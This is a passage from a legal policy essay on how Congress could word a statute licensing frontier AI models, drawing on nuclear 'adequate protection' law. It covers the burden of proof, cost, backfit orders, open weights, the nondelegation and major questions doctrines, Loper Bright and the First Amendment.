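The nuclear phrase needs one addition so that the Agency does not consider only the average risk per person. Congress could require the Agency to consider "both the likelihood of harm and the number of people a single event could harm".

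### Confidence and burden of proof

Congress could set the required degree of confidence in protection at "reasonable assurance", "more likely than not", or "95% confidence". Under "more likely than not", the Agency could approve a model that it thought had a 49% chance of being unsafe. An AI model has no safety margin like Oyster Creek's to make up for such a weak standard of proof. A developer might meet the stricter-sounding 95% requirement by running thousands of tests of the wrong kind.

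"Reasonable assurance" avoids both problems but doesn't specify how much assurance is enough. Congress could guide the Agency by adding: "The more severe and lasting the possible harm, the greater the assurance must be." The Agency could then approve a coding assistant with modest abilities on fairly limited evidence, but would need much better evidence for a model that could help someone design a virus.

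The burden of proof depends on the verb and on who has to act first:

- "No developer may use or release a frontier model until it has shown, and the Agency has found, reasonable assurance of adequate protection."
- "The Agency may prohibit the release of a frontier model if it finds that protection is inadequate."

The power to prohibit is close to the approach in the Romney bill, which provided that the office "may initiate a review" but did not require it to. An understaffed office could have let a model through without examining it.

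A review deadline can undermine a well-drafted burden of proof. Suppose the Agency has 90 days, the time the Romney bill allowed for a review, and receives inconclusive test results on day 89. If the statute treats silence as approval, the model goes on sale and the developer benefits from the missing evidence. If it treats silence as refusal, an idle or hostile Agency can block a model without giving a reason. A better rule would keep the model off the market but let the developer ask a court to order the Agency to decide within, say, 14 days, without the court itself judging whether the model was safe.

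### Cost below and above the floor

The plainest way to exclude cost is to name it:

- "In deciding whether protection is adequate, the Agency shall not consider the cost of safeguards, the commercial value of the model, or competition with other developers or countries."

Congress could instead say nothing about cost, as it did in the Atomic Energy Act, and hope that judges reach the same result as Judge Mikva. That would be riskier today. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the EPA had to consider cost before deciding whether it was "appropriate and necessary" to regulate hazardous emissions from power plants. Mikva relied on a different word, "adequate", and on the history of one statute, so another court might not extend his reasoning to AI.

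A separate clause would allow cost to count above the floor:

- "The Agency may require further safeguards if they would substantially increase safety and the increase justifies their cost."

Without this clause, a developer could argue that the Agency has no power to require anything once protection is adequate. Judges read section 161 of the Atomic Energy Act as giving the NRC that power, but a new statute might not contain a similar provision.

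Congress would also have to decide whether the lives a model might save can count towards adequacy. It could add: "The Agency may consider direct evidence that withholding a model would endanger life." The word "direct" is meant to cover a case such as a hospital network that needs repair, but not the claim that economic growth makes people healthier. Developers would argue for broad readings of the word. Congress might leave the sentence out if it wanted a simpler law and would accept some harmful delays.

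### The written finding

The Romney bill required the office to explain a prohibition to the developer, who could then ask for another review and appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. It required no similar explanation for approving a model. An official with a difficult case and little time would have found it easier to approve the model than to prohibit it.

Two wordings would treat the decisions more evenly:

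- "The Agency shall publish a written finding before it approves or refuses a model."
- "The finding shall identify the evidence, the assumptions on which it depends, and any serious doubt that remains."

The requirement to record doubts would help when circumstances change. If the Agency had recorded that its approval of a model assumed nobody could steal it, it would know at once to review the approval after a theft. The Agency would have to keep some details secret, such as a working method for defeating the safeguards, but it could give them to a court in a sealed annex.

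Someone must also be able to challenge an approval. In June 2025 the Supreme Court rejected Texas's challenge to an NRC licence for storing nuclear waste because Texas had not been a party to the licensing proceeding. An AI statute could let "any person whom the model could endanger" submit evidence and seek review. A frontier model might endanger everyone, so Congress would probably have to limit who could demand a full hearing while still letting anyone submit test results.

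### Thresholds by rule

Congress could fix capability thresholds in the statute, allow the Agency to set them, or order it to. Thresholds fixed by Congress would soon be out of date, while an Agency that merely "may" set them might prefer to keep its discretion. A duty could read:

- "Within one year the Agency shall set by rule the abilities that require safeguards, and the safeguards they require. It shall review both every six months. It shall set numerical limits where the evidence supports them."

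Schuett and colleagues warn that specific rules can encourage box-ticking, so the statute should let the Agency look beyond its thresholds when it has reason to think they miss a danger in a particular model.

The same duty could cover the definition of a frontier model. The Romney bill set the threshold at 10^26 operations and had the Secretary of Commerce recommend changes to Congress at least every two years. ARI would have the regulator adjust that threshold and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities. ARI's approach is faster, but it lets the Agency enlarge its own jurisdiction.

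Ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for a six-month review. For a significant rule, Mark and Scher count as much as 90 days for White House review of the proposal, usually 30 to 60 for public comment, and another 90 for review of the final version. That adds up to as much as 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule. A separate law on government paperwork requires clearance to send the same questions to ten or more companies, which can take another 208 days. Congress can exempt the Agency from these steps, and Mark and Scher think it should.

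A complete exemption would remove a useful check, since outsiders often notice mistakes in a draft rule. As a compromise, a new threshold could take effect immediately but lapse after 180 days unless the Agency has taken comments and confirmed it by then.

### A backfit clause for models already in use

An AI developer needs less protection from backfits than a reactor owner does, because it can alter a model on its own servers in an afternoon. Its customers may need some protection, though. A hospital that has built its appointment system around a model could struggle to schedule patients if the model were withdrawn overnight.

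An AI version could read:

1. "The Agency may order a change to an approved model, including its weights, instructions, tools, filters, monitoring or terms of access, or to the procedures and staff that operate it."
2. "The Agency shall order any change that adequate protection requires, whatever it costs."
3. "The Agency may order any other change only if it would substantially increase safety and the increase justifies the cost to the developer and to users."
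4. "If waiting would leave the public without adequate protection, the order takes effect at once and the Agency shall publish its reasons within 14 days."
5. "The Agency shall allow the least disruptive change that restores adequate protection."

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. The reference to procedures and staff follows the Code of Federal Regulations, which counts a change in the organisation needed to run a reactor as a backfit. For AI, the reference would cover an order to have staff watch for suspicious accounts at night.

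Suppose someone publishes a trick that gets usable weapons instructions from a model handling 100 million requests a day. If the Agency had to spend 30 days on an analysis first, the model would answer 3 billion requests before the order took effect. The clause on urgent orders would let the Agency order the developer that same day to block the dangerous subject. A hospital using the model could continue booking appointments, and the Agency could consider withdrawing the model completely if the block failed.

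Developers also change their own models all the time, sometimes without announcing it, so the statute would have to specify which of those changes need a new finding. Three definitions are possible:

- "any change to the model"
- "any change to the model's weights"
- "any change that could increase a dangerous ability or weaken a safeguard, compared with the version the Agency last approved"

The broadest definition would have developers constantly filing trivial changes with the Agency. A definition limited to weights would miss some of the most dangerous changes, because a developer can connect the model to laboratory equipment or switch off its monitoring without changing the weights.

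The definition based on danger covers those changes, but the developer must first judge whether a change could be dangerous. Congress could reduce the temptation to understate the danger by requiring the developer to record every change and rerun a fixed set of tests. The developer should not need permission to strengthen a safeguard or withdraw a model.

Comparing each new version with the last approved one prevents gradual drift. Suppose the Agency approved a model that helps 20% of novices complete a dangerous laboratory step, and that 40% would be unacceptable. Each update adds one percentage point. If the developer compares each version only with the one before, every change looks minor, yet after 20 updates the model helps 40% of novices.

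Congress could also make approvals expire after a year. The developer would then have to prove safety again, rather than keep its approval until the Agency found a fault. The expiry date would rarely matter for models used for only a few months, but an old model that remained in use because thousands of businesses depended on it would have to pass a review with current tests.

Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins, because the Constitution requires a fair procedure before the government takes away a protected interest. The statute could state that an approval "gives no right to continue using a model once the Agency finds that reasonable assurance is lacking". It could also give the developer a prompt hearing after an urgent order.

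### When the weights are public

None of this works once a developer has published a model's weights. Mark and Scher point out that weights are software, which people can copy and distribute at will. ARI would let the government recall a deployed model, but a recall works only where someone is willing or obliged to obey it. The Agency could order the developer to take down its download page and American cloud companies to stop hosting the model. It could not retrieve copies from private computers or from servers in countries that refused to help.

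The developer cannot reliably fix those copies either. It can publish a safer version, but people who want the dangerous one will keep it. They can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, and they have no reason to run the developer's filters or monitoring.

Regulators therefore cannot respond to uncertainty in the usual way, by approving a model cautiously and watching what happens. Suppose someone discovers a dangerous use a year after release. The danger might last a day if the model runs only on the developer's servers, but roughly 1,000 times as long if the weights are public and the model stays useful for another three years.

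Congress could respond in different ways:

- "Release includes publishing a model's weights."
- "In reviewing a proposal to publish weights, the Agency shall assume that nobody can withdraw the model and that users will remove any safeguard they are able to remove."
- "No developer may publish the weights of a frontier model."

If the statute only included publication in the definition of release, as the Romney bill did, the Agency would have to work out why publication is different. A ban on publication would be simple, but it would also cover models too weak to do much harm and stop independent researchers from finding faults in models they can study only if they are published. The clause about assumptions holds every model to the same level of safety and changes only which safeguards count. Developers could publish a weak model, and they could still offer a model that was safe only because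 of its filters through their own servers, though they could not publish it.

The backfit clause would need an exception for open models, so that a developer is not in breach for failing to retrieve copies beyond its control. The developer could still have to warn the public, stop distributing the model and help the makers of vulnerable software. These steps would not restore the protection the Agency had found when it approved the release, so the decision to let a developer publish weights would be permanent.

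### Has Congress given away too much?

A company that lost its case before the Agency could argue that Congress had no right to leave so much to officials. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give its lawmaking power to anyone else. But it may let an agency fill in a law's details if it provides an "intelligible principle" for the agency to follow.

The most recent major ruling is the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers, schools and libraries, and a federal agency decides how much they pay. The challengers said that Congress had to put a number on the payments. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for six justices, disagreed. She imagined a law that let the agency collect up to $5 trillion. It would contain the number the challengers wanted but would hardly restrain the agency,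 and a limit in words could restrain it much more.

This supports using a standard without a number. The law required payments "sufficient" to support the subsidies, and Kagan read the word to mean adequate or necessary, which set both a minimum and a maximum. She noted that if you asked a friend to order sufficient food for five people, you would not expect 500 boxes of pizza. She also cited with approval the Court's earlier decision upholding air quality limits "requisite to protect the public health".

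But Kagan also asked what the money had to be sufficient *for*. The Court upheld the telephone law because Congress had specified who should benefit and which services they should get. An AI statute that required adequate protection against unspecified "dangers" would be weak on this point. Congress must also give more guidance when it grants more power, and Kagan repeated that an agency whose decisions affect the whole economy needs more guidance than one that defines a technical term. The list of harms would therefore help more in defending the statute in court than any definition of "adequate", as would a limit on the power to extend the list, such as the requirement that a new danger be of similar severity.

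If "adequate" sets a maximum as well as a minimum, as Kagan's reading of "sufficient" suggests, the Agency could not use the adequate protection standard to require more. This is another reason to write a separate clause for further safeguards.

The Court also allowed a private company to help run the fund because the company only made recommendations, which the agency could revise. An AI law could use private auditors on the same terms if it added that "only the Agency may make a finding of adequate protection".

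A nondelegation challenge seems unlikely to succeed. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935, and the Harvard Law Review's comment on *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025) calls the doctrine "remarkably lax". The comment also notes that four justices had signalled support for a stricter doctrine six years earlier. Three justices dissented in 2025, so it is still worth giving the law clear boundaries. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, one of the decision's guardrails is that courts and the public must be able to tell whether an agency has followed the law. Published thresholds and written findings would help them judge this.

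### Has Congress given enough?

A vaguely worded AI statute could also fail under the major questions doctrine, which requires Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great national importance. In 2022 the Supreme Court relied on the doctrine to reject an EPA plan that would have moved electricity production from coal to cleaner sources. The EPA had authority to choose the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants, but the Court did not think those words clearly covered reorganising the energy market.

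In the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the government argued that a 1977 emergency law allowed the President to impose tariffs because it let him "regulate" importation. Six justices ruled against him. Three of them relied on the major questions doctrine and saw no exception to it for emergencies or foreign affairs. The other three relied on ordinary statutory interpretation. Both groups' reasoning is useful to a drafter because all six justices thought Congress would have mentioned tariffs if it had meant to allow them.

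A law that told the Agency to "regulate frontier models" would invite the same objection. Mark and Scher have "no doubt" that approving AI models would raise a major question, given that private investment in AI exceeded $100 billion in 2024 alone. They think Congress need not list every policy, as long as the text makes clear that the main ones are within the agency's power. The safest course is to list the strongest powers by name:

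- "The Agency may refuse, limit, suspend or withdraw permission to use or release a frontier model, including permission to publish its weights, even if the decision has major effects on the national economy."

The final words are meant to keep a court from treating a large effect as evidence that Congress never intended it. If Congress wants the Agency to be able to stop training, it should add "train", since a judge might not infer that power from "use or release".

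If developers are to pay for their reviews, Congress should include a separate clause stating that the Agency "shall charge fees sufficient to cover the cost of reviewing models". In the tariff case, the Court noted that the government could not point to any statute in which the power to regulate included the power to tax. After the telephone case, Congress probably would not have to name an amount.

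### Who decides what adequate means?

For forty years, courts that found a statute ambiguous accepted any reasonable interpretation by the agency in charge. This was called *Chevron* deference, after a 1984 case. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court abolished it and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means.

The Court also accepted that some statutes are best read as leaving a judgement to the agency. Congress may let an agency define a term or fill in details, or may use a word that leaves it some flexibility. The judge then checks that the agency has stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. If the law isn't read this way, a judge could decide what "adequate protection" means and replace the Agency's view with another, which would be a serious problem for a law built around an undefined term.

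*Chevron Overturned* (Morgan Lewis, 2024) notes that one of the Court's examples came from nuclear law. Section 5846 of title 42 requires companies to report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard", a term Congress left the NRC to define by regulation. The law firm argues that the NRC never depended much on *Chevron*. Fewer than a third of the appeals decisions on NRC actions since 1984 mentioned it, and it affected the result in only a few. Courts deferred to the NRC mainly because of the Atomic Energy Act, which they have called "virtually unique" in how much it leaves to the agency.

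An AI agency would not automatically get the same treatment, and even the NRC has not always received it. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that the Act did not let the NRC license the waste storage site that Texas opposed, and invoked the major questions doctrine. The Supreme Court reversed in 2025 without deciding whether the NRC could license the site.

After *Loper Bright*, judges decide what the statute means, including whether the Agency may consider cost. Whether a particular model's filters are good enough depends on evidence and technical judgement. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *After Chevron* (2024) explains that courts must still give significant deference to agencies' factual findings and discretionary decisions.

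Some questions fall between these, such as whether "adequate protection" allows the Agency to compare a new model with dangerous models already on sale. The Agency would call this a safety judgement, and a developer would call it a matter of law. The Romney bill settled the question in its text by measuring danger against what a person could do "without access to a covered frontier artificial intelligence model", so a developer could not have justified a new model by pointing to a rival's. Congress can avoid much litigation by answering such questions in the statute.

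For the questions it wants to leave open, it should name the decision-maker:

- "adequate protection, as the Agency determines"
- "adequate protection, as the Agency shall define by rule and apply to each model"
- "adequate protection"

The bare phrase might be enough, since "adequate" is the kind of flexible word the Court had in mind, and the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* suggests that without *Chevron*, courts may more readily find that a statute delegates authority. But adding a few words has no downside and removes most of the doubt. The version with a duty to define is the safest because it resembles the nuclear example that the Court approved. It also requires the Agency to commit publicly to a definition.

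That commitment has legal value. Even where judges decide for themselves, they may give weight to an agency's view if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time. They would give much less weight to the views of an Agency that changed its idea of adequacy with every President.

### Is a licence to release a model a licence to speak?

The First Amendment bars Congress from abridging the freedom of speech, and courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission before someone speaks. A developer could argue that a model consists of code, that its answers are speech, and that the Agency is a censor.

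The Supreme Court has not ruled on either claim, and the lower courts give some support to both sides. In the 1990s a federal court agreed with the mathematician Daniel Bernstein that the government could not require him to get a licence before publishing his encryption program. Mark and Scher, who favour restricting dangerous models, expect training algorithms to receive similar protection because engineers write, read and discuss them. They do not expect the same for model weights, because these are trillions of numbers that serve as instructions for a machine and that nobody can read as an argument.

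They think a model's answers are probably protected speech, at least when a person uses the model to express something or wants to read the result. But in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide was not ready to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that early stage. Congress would be unwise to rely on either outcome.

If a court did apply the First Amendment, the result would depend largely on whether the law targeted what a model expresses or what it can do. Courts have upheld restrictions aimed at what software does, even when they accepted that code can be expressive. A limit on a model's ability to break into computers is easy to describe as that kind of restriction. A rule that a model must refuse to explain how to make a virus more infectious is harder to describe that way, because it singles out a subject. The government would then have to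 show that the rule was narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest.

The government might succeed in defending such a mandate in court. In 2010 the Supreme Court let it bar an organisation from teaching peaceful negotiation to two designated terrorist groups, without proof that either was about to attack. Mark and Scher think that help with biological weapons would fit this precedent fairly well, but that some judges may find a loss of control over AI too abstract.

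Several additions would strengthen the statute:

- "The Agency shall not refuse or limit a model because of the opinions it expresses."
- "This Act does not restrict the publication of research, or of source code other than model weights."
- "The Agency shall not require a model to withhold more information than adequate protection requires."

Because research is exempt, a paper on a better training method could help a careless company build a dangerous model. But a law that required permission to publish research would be much easier to challenge, and the Agency could still refuse to approve the model.

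A harder conflict concerns the Agency's discretion. Under *Loper Bright*, the Agency benefits if Congress has clearly left the judgement to it. But under the First Amendment, a licensing law is suspect if it leaves officials too free to refuse a licence, because they could use vague standards to punish speakers they dislike. The duty to set thresholds by rule offers a way to address both concerns. The Agency would still use its judgement when writing the thresholds, but developers would know before applying which abilities could lead to a refusal.

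The burden of proof is an even harder problem. When officials license speech because of its content, they must decide promptly, the applicant must be able to go to court, and the government must bear the burden of justifying a refusal. The last requirement conflicts with nuclear licensing, where the applicant bears the burden of proof. It would not apply if the court considered the law content-neutral, which is another reason to define the dangers by what a model can do.

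Congress could prepare for losing a First Amendment challenge by including a fallback clause: "If a court holds that the First Amendment requires the government to justify a refusal, the Agency shall bear that burden in court, and the rest of this Act remains in force." The developer would still have to submit its evidence and wait for a decision, so the Agency would at least know what it was refusing. But the developer could win if the evidence was inconclusive. If it had applied to publish the model's weights, no later order could undo their release.
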